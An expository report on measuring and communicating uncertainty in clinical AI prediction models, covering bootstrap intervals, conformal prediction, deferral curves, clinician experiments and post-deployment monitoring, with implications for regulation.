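Calibration is a property of groups. A model is well calibrated at a predicted risk of 20% if 20% of the patients given that prediction have the event, even though some of them may have a true risk of 5% and others 50%.

One way to examine an individual prediction is to ask how much it would change if the developers had happened to collect data on different patients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, call this model instability and recommend that models come with an indication of it. A general way to measure it is bootstrapping:

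1. From a dataset of 500 patients, draw 500 at random, returning each one before the next draw. Some patients will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Build the model again from the start on this new sample, and record the risk it gives the patient in question.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. The middle 95% of the recorded risks is the patient's 95% uncertainty interval.

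Riley and colleagues did this for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one version on 40,830 patients and another on a random 500 of them, with 10,000 bootstrap repetitions for each. Predictions from the 500-patient version were far less stable. It gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor might send home a patient with an 8% risk but would treat a 58% risk as an emergency, so the 24% estimate is little help in deciding what to do.

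The repetitions can also change the best estimate. In an example about prostate cancer, a man wants a biopsy if his risk is at least 5%. The standard calculation gives 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. Differences this small matter only for people whose risk is close to their threshold.

This kind of interval covers only one source of epistemic uncertainty, the limited number of patients. Barreñada and colleagues measured how much it leaves out, using models that estimate the risk of ovarian cancer. They made 594 versions of the modelling process, which differed in model type, tumour measurement, handling of missing values, and the hospital that supplied the data. For each version, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples, then applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

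When only the training sample of 10,000 patients changed, a patient's estimated risk varied over a range of 4 percentage points on average. When the modelling process changed too, the average range was 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. The models were about equally good overall, with an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. The 39 points is not a general estimate, because the training data at this size were synthetic and different versions of the modelling process would have produced a different range. But it does show that an interval that accounts only for changes in the training sample can be far too narrow.

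Barreñada and colleagues argue that an average benefit is still enough for hospitals to justify using such a model, even when another equally good model would give the same patient different advice. On that view, individual intervals are useful for a conversation with a patient but are a poor test of whether a product should be on sale.

Intervals are also hard for outsiders to check. An evaluator can observe whether a patient has the event, but not whether the patient's true risk was 24%. To check an interval, the evaluator would have to repeat the bootstrapping, which requires the development data and code, or get the bootstrapped models from the developer. Riley and colleagues list what a developer could release to make this possible and acknowledge that most models allow users to calculate only a single risk.

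Without those materials, an evaluator can put an interval around the calibration curve instead. In one test of a breast cancer model, patients with a predicted 80% risk of recurrence had an actual risk between 78% and 100%. That interval is less specific to each patient than a bootstrap interval, because it applies to everyone with the same prediction, but an evaluator can calculate it from predictions and outcomes alone.

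### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a method that outputs a set of possible answers. Gammerman, Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025). Medicine was slow to adopt it. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) found 14 papers on clinical uses, most of them written without input from practising clinicians.

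The usual form is split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set, which is a group of patients with reference labels whom the developers did not use for training. With 99 such patients and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Run the model on each calibration patient and calculate a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true label. If a patient has a bleed and the model gave a bleed a probability of 0.92, the score is 0.08. High scores mean that the model did badly.
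2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. The general rule is to multiply the number of patients plus one by the target, here 100 × 0.9, and round up.
3. Suppose the 90th score is 0.70. For each new patient, keep every label whose score would be 0.70 or less. That means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a new patient a probability of 0.95 for a bleed and 0.05 for no bleed, the set contains one label, "bleed". If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the set contains both labels. This set rules out neither possibility, and the case goes to a clinician.

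The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds regardless of the model's quality or whether its probabilities are calibrated, but a distribution shift can undermine it by making new patients unlike the old ones.

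This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, for several reasons.

A poor model can meet the coverage target by producing large sets, so coverage means little without the average set size. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* compared several versions of the method on a model that grades narrowing of the spinal canal. With a target of 95%, one version reached 100% coverage by including all four possible grades for every patient.

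A model with 90% coverage can be right less than 90% of the time when it gives a single answer. If 600 of 1,000 patients get both possible labels and 400 get one, the 600 sets with both labels always include the correct one. Only 300 of the 400 single answers, or 75%, then have to be right to reach 90% coverage overall. A doctor who saw "90% guaranteed" next to a single answer would probably think that answer had a 90% chance of being right.

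The 90% is an average over all patients too. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a tool with 89.5% coverage overall, but 94% for men and 85% for women. Developers can correct this by running the three steps separately for each group, but each group then needs enough calibration patients of its own. They can also run the steps separately for each label, so that the tool reaches 90% both for patients with a bleed and for patients without one.

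The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 patients in the set, a particular product's real coverage would usually lie between about 83% and 95%, depending on which patients were selected. With 999, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. Shortfalls of this size may be due to chance, so a rule would need to specify how large a shortfall is acceptable.

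Someone also has to choose the target. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of patients with advanced lung cancer, set it at 80% because 90% or 95% would have left many more patients with an ambiguous result. The study also had to handle empty sets, which occur when no label has a high enough probability. If the 90th score in the example above had been 0.20, a label would need a probability of at least 0.80, and the patient with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would get neither label. The study counted empty sets as ambiguous, which is the cautious choice.

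Conformal prediction is most informative when there are many possible answers. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* applies it to a model that classifies inherited eye diseases, where an easy case may get one candidate and an ambiguous case may get several. With only two labels, conformal prediction amounts to setting a confidence threshold below which the software gives no definite answer.

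The method also works for measurements. For software that measures the volume of a bleed, the score could be the difference between the software's figure and an expert's. If the 90th smallest difference among 99 patients is 6 ml, a measurement of 30 ml becomes an interval from 24 to 36 ml.

The method is attractive for regulation mainly because it can be added from outside the model. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* points out that it works with any model that outputs probabilities and doesn't require changing the model. A hospital with 99 labelled cases of its own could carry out all three steps in a spreadsheet.

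### The deferral curve

If software passes uncertain cases to a clinician, the question is whether it passes on the right ones. To find out, sort the test cases from most to least confident. Calculate the error rate when the software answers only the most confident 20%, then the most confident 40%, and so on up to all of them. These are invented results for 1,000 scans:

| Scans answered | Scans deferred | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered scans |
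|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 400 | 600 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 600 | 400 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 800 | 200 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |

Deferring the least confident fifth of scans removes half of the errors. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the error rate would stay at about 10% in every row. If confidence ranked the scans perfectly, the 100 errors would be the 100 least confident answers, and the software could answer the other 900 scans without a mistake. Real products fall in between. The curve works for any measure of confidence, so it allows a fair comparison between products built in different ways.

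In this example, the "zero error" systems that Chua and colleagues want for the riskiest uses are not achievable, because two of the 200 most confident answers are wrong. Even if software made no mistakes on 200 scans, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

A single error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. At Emory, where 6.5% of scans showed a bleed, software that always answered "no bleed" would miss every bleed but have an error rate of only 6.5%. Separate curves for missed bleeds and false alarms avoid this problem.

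These terms can mislead anyone drafting a rule. Machine-learning papers often call the share of cases answered "coverage" and the deferral curve a "risk–coverage curve", but "coverage" means something else in conformal prediction. The white blood cell study includes a figure called a risk–coverage curve in which the error rate rises as coverage falls, whereas in a deferral curve the error rate should fall.

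### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreement between models

Some methods flag cases in which the model should not be trusted, whatever probability it gives. A detector of unfamiliar inputs turns each scan into a list of numbers that summarises its features, then measures how far a new scan's list is from those of the most similar scans in the training data. It gives a warning if that distance is greater than it is for, say, 99% of ordinary scans. Bellotti and Zhao describe how conformal methods can do this with a controlled rate of false warnings. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's research on a related problem, detecting changes in the inputs of devices already in use.

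Testers can evaluate such a detector by mixing ordinary cases with cases it should catch, such as children's scans for a model trained on adults, and measuring the share of each group that triggers a warning. A warning means only that a scan is unusual, and the model may still be right about it.

Ensembles help distinguish between the two patients with a 50% risk. Developers train several versions of a model, for example five networks with different random starting values, and compare their predictions. If the five versions predict 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52% for the first patient, the uncertainty is probably due to chance. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for the second, the average is the same, but the data are not enough to determine the risk. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 1 point for the first patient and 28 for the second.

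Five networks need about five times as much computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computing. It runs the same scan through a single network many times, with different parts of the network switched off at random. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) lists both methods among the common approaches in medical research. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because versions trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

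### Which metric suits which task

The FDA's *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a research programme on how to choose metrics for different tasks, not a requirement to use them. One aim of the programme is to let FDA reviewers assess whether the uncertainty a device reports is well calibrated. The table below matches uncertainty-aware metrics to tasks.

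| Task | Example | What to measure | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging urgent cases | Suspected brain bleed | Deferral curves for missed cases and for false alarms | The score behind each flag, and reference labels |
| Predicting a risk | Sepsis, growth of a bleed | Calibration plot and Brier score, alongside AUC | Predicted risks and outcomes |
| Choosing among diagnoses | Inherited eye disease | Coverage and average set size, and calibration for every diagnosis | The probability of each diagnosis, and reference labels |
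| Measuring | Volume of a bleed | Coverage and average width of the intervals | Intervals and expert measurements |
| Outlining | Edge of a tumour | Calibration pixel by pixel: of the pixels with an 80% probability of being tumour, the share that experts marked | The probability for each pixel, and expert outlines |
| Any task, on unusual patients | Children's scans in a model trained on adults | Share of unfamiliar cases and of ordinary cases that trigger a warning | Warnings on a test set that includes unfamiliar cases |
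| Predicting a risk, for one patient | Death after a heart attack | Width of the bootstrap interval | Development data and code, or the repeated models |

A regulator with reference labels could use a product's outputs to check everything in the table except the bootstrap interval, with no access to the product's inner workings. Without reference labels, the regulator could measure only how often the software is unsure, using the share of cases it defers, the average size of its sets, and the share of inputs it marks as unfamiliar. These figures are easy to collect, but they cannot show whether the uncertain cases are the ones the software gets wrong.

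Many products do not provide the outputs that these checks need. Scaida reports one of two possible results, from which a regulator can calculate sensitivity and specificity, but not calibration, conformal coverage or a deferral curve. A rule requiring uncertainty-aware metrics for such a product would first have to make the manufacturer disclose the score behind each result, at least to the regulator.

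## Do uncertainty metrics hold up in hospitals, and do clinicians use them well?

Disclosing the scores behind a product's results would benefit patients only if the uncertainty metrics calculated from those scores stayed accurate in the hospitals using the product and helped clinicians make better decisions. Neither is certain, because conformal guarantees fail in predictable ways and, in the experiments that measured accuracy, clinicians who saw uncertainty figures mostly changed their behaviour without getting more answers right.

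### Coverage among the sick

Suppose that software screens 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are healthy and 100 are sick. Its prediction sets contain the true answer for 855 of the healthy patients and 45 of the sick ones, or 900 of 1,000 overall, so it meets a 90% coverage target. But coverage is 95% among the healthy and only 45% among the sick, so more than half of the sick patients get a set that leaves out their disease. This can happen even when the method is applied correctly, because most calibration patients are healthy and their scores largely determine the threshold.

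Calibrating each label separately fixes this, but it takes more labelled cases. If 10% of patients are sick, a hospital needs about 990 labelled cases to get 99 sick ones. At Emory's 6.5% rate of brain bleeds, it would need about 1,520 scans. A 90% target requires at least nine sick patients, and a 95% target requires at least 19. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if every patient's set includes "sick".

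Separate calibration also makes the sets larger. To raise coverage of the sick from 45% to 90%, the software has to include the label "sick" at much lower probabilities. More healthy people then get both labels, which leaves clinicians with more ambiguous cases to resolve. The larger sets are justified when a missed disease does more harm than an extra check.

A developer needs many more cases if a regulator also wants 90% coverage by age and sex. Two sexes, three age bands and two labels make 12 groups, and the rarest group determines how many cases the developer must collect. If one patient in 200 is a young woman with the disease, finding 99 such patients takes about 19,800 labelled cases.

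### Why no method can guarantee 90% for each patient

A doctor would like the 90% figure to apply to the patient in the room, but no useful method can achieve this without further assumptions.

Suppose a method had at least 90% coverage for every possible scan in every possible population. A new scan is almost never identical to one in the calibration set, so two populations could produce the same calibration data and differ only in whether everyone or no one with that exact scan has a bleed. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two populations, so to reach 90% coverage in both, the method's set has to include "bleed" at least 90% of the time and "no bleed" at least 90% of the time. The set must therefore contain both labels at least 80% of the time, even if any radiologist could see the bleed at a glance.

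To estimate uncertainty for an individual patient, we can assume that similar scans tend to have similar answers. This is usually reasonable, and machine learning relies on it. But somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and for a patient with a rare combination of features there may be no data to check that decision. A regulator can demand 90% coverage for named groups, but can't meaningfully demand it for individuals. A product label that implied 90% coverage for each patient would mislead doctors.

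### Small calibration sets

Papers on conformal prediction often advertise that the coverage guarantee holds however few calibration patients there are. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, the lung cancer study that chose an 80% target, makes this claim. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, accept the mathematics but argue that the guarantee gives false comfort. The 90% coverage figure is an average over possible calibration sets, so it applies to a hospital that collects fresh labelled patients before each round of use. In practice a hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and applies the same threshold to every patient who follows. If the calibration patients were unusually easy cases, coverage stays too low until the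 hospital recalibrates.

With 99 calibration patients, real coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, provided no two scores tie. Its variance is (90 × 10)/(100² × 101), which makes the standard deviation about 3 percentage points. The same calculation for other sizes, always with a 90% target, gives:

| Calibration patients | Standard deviation of real coverage | Chance that real coverage is below 85% |
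|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | close to 0 |

Kladny and colleagues found nearly the same thing in real images. They trained a model on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, then calibrated it repeatedly on small batches of other images. Average coverage was above 90% at every batch size. But with batches of 10 images, 19% of calibrations produced coverage below 85%, and such shortfalls disappeared only when the batch size reached 200.

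They conclude that guarantees for a single calibration become useful only with very large calibration sets, which medicine often lacks. This seems too pessimistic for common conditions. Emory's scanners recorded 3,136 brain bleeds in a year, so a hospital of that size would see 200 in less than four weeks, although specialists would still have to label them. For rare diseases the worry is justified. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest. The team's hospital had scans from 132 patients treated between 2010 and 2024, 47 of them with high-risk tumours, and the team used all the scans for training and testing.

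A fairly large calibration set can still contain few examples of some diagnoses. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, set aside about 500 cases for calibration. A diagnosis that makes up 2% of cases would have about 10 examples in a set that size, which puts it in the top row of the table.

A manufacturer with few calibration patients can compensate by setting a higher threshold. With 99 patients, using the 95th score as the threshold instead of the 90th makes it about 97% likely that real coverage is at least 90%, but it again makes the sets larger. A rule that required only "90% coverage" would leave this choice to the manufacturer, so it would also need to specify how sure the manufacturer must be that coverage will reach 90%.

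### A different hospital

More calibration data does not help if the new patients come from a different population. Eniolade (2026) studied this problem in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease. Eniolade trained five models on 279 of the patients, used 60 for conformal calibration with a 90% coverage target, and tested on the remaining 61. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98%, and four of the five models met the target.

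Eniolade then applied the same models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom had kidney disease. Coverage fell to between 21% and 25%. AUC fell from a perfect 1.00 for all five models to between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing.

The prediction sets gave little sign of trouble, since none of the five models gave any Boston patient both labels. The logistic regression model gave every patient exactly one label and was right for 23.7% of them. It had most likely labelled everyone as diseased, since 23 of the 97 patients, also 23.7%, had the disease. However, XGBoost returned an empty set for 53% of the patients, which a well-designed interface could treat as a warning.

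These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary move between hospitals. Seven of the 24 inputs did not exist in the Boston data, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a validation. A hospital that connected a product with seven missing inputs should catch the error by checking the inputs, without any uncertainty metric. And a model that ranks every test patient perfectly has probably learned from data that are too easy. The study does establish that a product can have a valid 90% guarantee at one hospital and coverage below 25% at another while its outputs look just as definite.

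Recalibrating on local patients would restore coverage, but it can't make a poor model useful. If the model were no better than guessing, the sets would have to contain both labels for more than half of the Boston patients to reach 90% coverage. That would at least show clinicians that the software was no help there.

How well other kinds of confidence score work also depends on the population. *Answer or Defer? (2026)* tested eight vision-language models, which take both images and text, by asking whether brain MRI slices showed a tumour and how confident the models were in their answers. In all eight, the relationship between confidence and correctness reversed between patients with a brain tumour and healthy volunteers, because confidence depended more on which answer the model gave than on whether it was right. If a model is always more confident when it answers "tumour", high confidence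 will accompany correct answers in people who have tumours and wrong answers in people who don't.

### What clinicians do with a confidence score

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-rays, clinicians said they wanted software to show its level of certainty and where it was likely to fail. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

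*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on whether uncertainty information helps. The researchers randomly assigned 257 medical students in China to four groups and gave each student 15 prescribing problems with five possible drugs. After an initial judgement, each student received advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Two groups saw a single recommended drug, such as drug B, and the other two saw probabilities for the top two drugs, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. One group in each pair also got a written explanation. Accuracy here means the final probability that students gave to the correct drug.

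| What students saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Without explanations, probabilities made no significant difference overall. They made students more sceptical, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On these figures, showing probabilities helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 30% of the time. The effects would differ in size for a different product, but the pattern is a problem for a mandate because it suggests that general scepticism helps least with the most accurate software. A better display would have to make users more sceptical specifically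 when the AI is wrong.

Khanna and colleagues stress that explanations did more harm when students also saw probabilities. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a bare recommendation, and the smaller loss was not statistically significant. They suggest that a fluent explanation reduces the doubt that a 70% probability should cause. This is plausible, but explanations removed most, not all, of the protection that probabilities gave. In the paper's table, students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still did slightly better on wrong advice than students who saw a bare recommendation (11.6% compared with 10.4%).

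Smaller studies with practising clinicians have had mixed results. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems (2025)* asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to judge breast ultrasound images with help from software that was right 81% of the time. When the software's confidence was below 90%, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence figure, but their accuracy did not change significantly. When confidence was 90% or more, their accuracy was very slightly lower, perhaps because they relied on the software too much. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain differences this small.

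In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis on fat-suppressed T2-weighted MRI*, nine physicians reviewed the software's outlines of infected tissue with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust and speed can both rise when physicians check less carefully, so these results do not show that the display made patients safer.

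Some overreliance persists even when users can see the model's uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI (2026)* gave five medical experts blood-cell images with a predicted cell type and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, the experts agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty, so the score may have misled the experts in some of those cases. The study had no comparison group without scores.

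Experts can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP (2026)*, which describes that experiment, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both came from much the same evidence. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* adds that the radiologists knew the scores were well calibrated, yet many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. This matters for a mandate because good calibration did not ensure that the radiologists used the scores well.

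Part of the problem may be how well clinicians know their own limits. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more with AI. This is plausible, because choosing between two opinions requires knowing how reliable each one is. The finding is only an association, but it suggests that doctors who judge their own reliability well benefit more from a calibrated product. Device rules apply only to the product, so they don't address how well doctors judge themselves.

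Even if clinicians use confidence scores perfectly, their decisions may improve little when the same cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for both people and software. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration (2026)* describes an earlier experiment in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases. A low confidence score helps most when the clinician has information the software lacks, such as the patient's history, or can order another test.

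There is less evidence on prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making (2024)* reports experiments in which people used sets effectively, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making (2025)* argues that theory does not settle how a person should use one. A clinician can use a calibrated probability directly to decide whether the benefits of treatment outweigh the harms, but can't use a set containing "bleed" and "no bleed" in the same way, because the set doesn't show which is more likely.

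*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction (2022)* makes experts choose an answer from the prediction set, so they don't have to judge when to trust the system. Its simulations suggest that this can improve accuracy. In a hospital, though, a doctor couldn't choose the correct diagnosis when the set left it out, which at 90% coverage would happen for about one patient in ten. Few doctors would accept that, and it would be hard to assign responsibility for the error.

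A prediction set may also not mean what a clinician would assume. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts had given the same images of cervical cells, and the two matched exactly only about a third of the time. A doctor who read a two-label set as the two diagnoses experts would disagree over would usually be wrong.

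### When the software declines to answer

Deferral appears to avoid these problems, since clinicians never see the doubtful answer. Most tests of deferral have been simulations on old data, in which researchers replace the software's answer with the clinician's recorded answer on each deferred case. This assumes that clinicians who know the software has deferred decide exactly as they would without it.

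Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. They used 45 cases, adapted from real patients, of acute respiratory failure, a severe form of breathing trouble. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them, or none. Clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six with it. Three of those six had at least one prediction that the deferral system would withhold. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction, while the other saw a message in place of the withheld ones saying that the model was deferring to them.

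These are the results for the conditions on which the system would defer:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got treatment for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions clearly reduced accuracy, and deferral removed about two-fifths of that loss. It eliminated nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. When the software withheld its pneumonia prediction, clinicians may have taken this as a hint that pneumonia was unlikely, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. Or the predictions still visible may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Going without antibiotics when they are needed for pneumonia can be more dangerous than getting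 them unnecessarily, so missed treatment is the worse error to leave in place.

The deferral system in this experiment was also better than a real one could be. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were correct. A real system has to rely on the model's confidence and would let some errors through.

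The size of these effects is uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, the clinicians were answering an online survey with no real patient at risk, and the researchers report finding a fault in its selection procedure after collecting the data. The rise in missed treatment under deferral was statistically significant, but the gap in accuracy between deferral and no AI was not. Under deferral, missed treatment rose by 2 points among the 78 participants who had used decision-support software before, and by 13 points among the rest. The experienced participants were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so experience may not be the cause, but training would be inexpensive to try.

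Some systems learn from past cases when to rely on the software, the clinician, or both together, but research on this approach is at an early stage. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data (2026)* is, by its own account, the first study to test it on real medical images with real human readings, whereas earlier work simulated the readers.

Deferral also sends work back to clinicians, sometimes nearly all of it. *MedJev (2026)*, which presents a model for medical images, reports 62% accuracy on all 36,286 test cases and 93% on the most confident 14%. To operate at 93%, a hospital would have to refer the other 86% of cases to its staff. In *Answer or Defer?*, no confidence threshold let any of the models meet a 5% error target on any group of brain slices. With a 10% target, one model, Gemma-4-12B, could handle about a quarter of the slices without deferring. A legal duty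 to defer uncertain cases would make products like these rarely answer. That may be the right outcome, but hospitals that bought them to save time would not expect it.

### Tying uncertainty to an action

One objection to the disappointing experiments is that they test the wrong thing, a number on a screen, when uncertainty is useful only if it triggers a specific action. Hekler and Buettner (2026) point out in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that one physician may consider a confidence of 0.7 reliable enough while another does not, and that the figure doesn't indicate what should happen next.

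Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, set out the fullest version of this idea, a framework that links the source of uncertainty to one of five responses:

| Situation | What the software does |
|---|---|
| An input is missing | Asks for it, for example a blood test |
| The inputs are complete but patients like this vary | Advises against further tests and accepts the uncertainty |
| A mistake would be serious | Hands the decision to a clinician |
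| Its advice conflicts with a hospital protocol | Withholds the advice, or alerts a supervisor if the risk is high |
| There are too few measurements over time | Recommends a later reassessment |

For the third row, the software multiplies its uncertainty by the severity of the possible harm and defers if the result exceeds a threshold. An uncertainty of 20% might therefore be acceptable when sorting routine cases but not when planning cancer surgery.

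Nobody has shown that the framework works. Zikos and colleagues illustrate it with one invented patient with diabetes and say they have not tested it with clinicians. They make a testable prediction that clinicians using it will order fewer inappropriate tests and break fewer protocols than clinicians using ordinary AI. The framework also requires separating uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, so a product would need an ensemble or something similar. The first row has some indirect support from Kopanitsa's hospital data, where calibration worsened most when inputs were missing or late. The row on handing over decisions looks less safe after the respiratory failure experiment, in which clinicians undertreated the conditions the software had left to them.

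A second read, in which another specialist examines the scan independently, adds information that handing the case back to the same clinician does not. Van Daalen and colleagues recommend treating an uncertain prediction like any other difficult case, by asking a colleague, ordering a biopsy or blood test, or waiting to see what happens if the disease progresses slowly. The lung cancer study similarly proposes closer monitoring or more biomarker tests for patients with an ambiguous set, but no change of treatment. These actions make sense, and each could be tested in a trial. A confidence score alone is harder to test because every clinician responds to it differently.

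Any automatic action needs a threshold, and van Daalen and colleagues warn that the threshold can become a "magic cutoff". Their example is a value of 2.5 on PET scans, which some doctors use to separate benign from malignant growths even though the measurement varies with the scanner and the patient's blood sugar. They prefer a traffic-light display with thresholds that each clinic sets for each model. This display still has cutoffs, so its advantage comes from setting them locally. This is a reason for regulators to require a documented plan for uncertain cases and not to set a single national threshold.

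### Is an unreliable figure worse than none?

None of these experiments directly compared an unreliable uncertainty figure with no figure, but an example shows when an unreliable one would do harm. Suppose software makes 100 errors on 1,000 scans, and a radiologist without a confidence score catches half of them. With a score, the radiologist checks the 200 least confident scans more carefully and catches 80% of the errors there, but relaxes on the other 800 and catches only 40%. The radiologist would then catch fewer errors with the score than without it if fewer than 25 of the 100 errors were among the 200 least confident scans.

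| Confidence score | Errors among the 200 least confident scans | Errors the radiologist catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 |
| Informative | 50 | 60 |
| Random | 20 | 48 |
| Misleading | 5 | 42 |

In this invented case, the score has to place at least 25 of the 100 errors in the least confident fifth to avoid doing net harm. A random score does slight harm because it shifts the radiologist's attention for no reason, and a misleading score does more. The reversal that *Answer or Defer?* found means that the same score can be informative in one group of patients and misleading in another. If the radiologist ignored the score, requiring it would neither help nor harm patients.

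Leaving out the uncertainty figure also affects decisions, because people seem to read a plain answer as a confident one. In the prescribing experiment, students often acted as if the AI were more accurate than its true 73%. When its advice was wrong and came without an explanation, they did so in 76% of decisions after seeing only a recommendation and 64% after seeing probabilities.

An unreliable uncertainty estimate can be worse than none, and the main protection is to test it on the hospital's own patients before clinicians see it. This is also a reason for regulation to treat measuring uncertainty and displaying it as separate duties. A manufacturer could report calibration and coverage to the regulator from the first day of sale, but radiologists would not see the estimate until local data showed that it distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

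## How does continuous monitoring work, and what can it miss?

A test on local patients covers only the weeks when the hospital runs it, whereas continuous monitoring repeats the measurements for as long as the product is in use. Some measurements are available within seconds of every scan, but accuracy, the most important one, depends on reference labels that can take months or years to accumulate. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concludes that direct evidence from live monitoring is still limited. Most of what researchers know therefore comes from simulations and replays of old hospital records.

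### What a hospital can watch

*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a guide to the safe use of AI in radiology, recommends checking both the model's inputs and its outputs. Before a scan reaches the model, software can confirm that it shows the right body part, that the scanner settings are within range and that the image is not too noisy. Afterwards, the hospital can track the mix of results, reject impossible ones (such as a bleed larger than the skull), and have experts review a sample.

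| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new scanner, missing blood results, older patients | A change in what the same inputs mean for patients (concept drift) | At once |
| Outputs | A sudden doubling of alerts | New errors that cancel out, such as extra missed bleeds alongside extra false alarms | At once |
| Accuracy against reference labels | Whether the model has got worse | Losses in small groups of patients, and recent losses | Days to years |
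| Clinicians' overrides | Cases where staff disagree with the model | Errors that staff accept | Hours to days |

Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. Clinicians override a tool when they disagree with it, but they may be wrong, like the radiologists who replaced accurate predictions with worse judgements. Clinicians who trust a tool too much won't override its mistakes, so a low override rate can mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking it. A sudden rise in overrides is still worth investigating.

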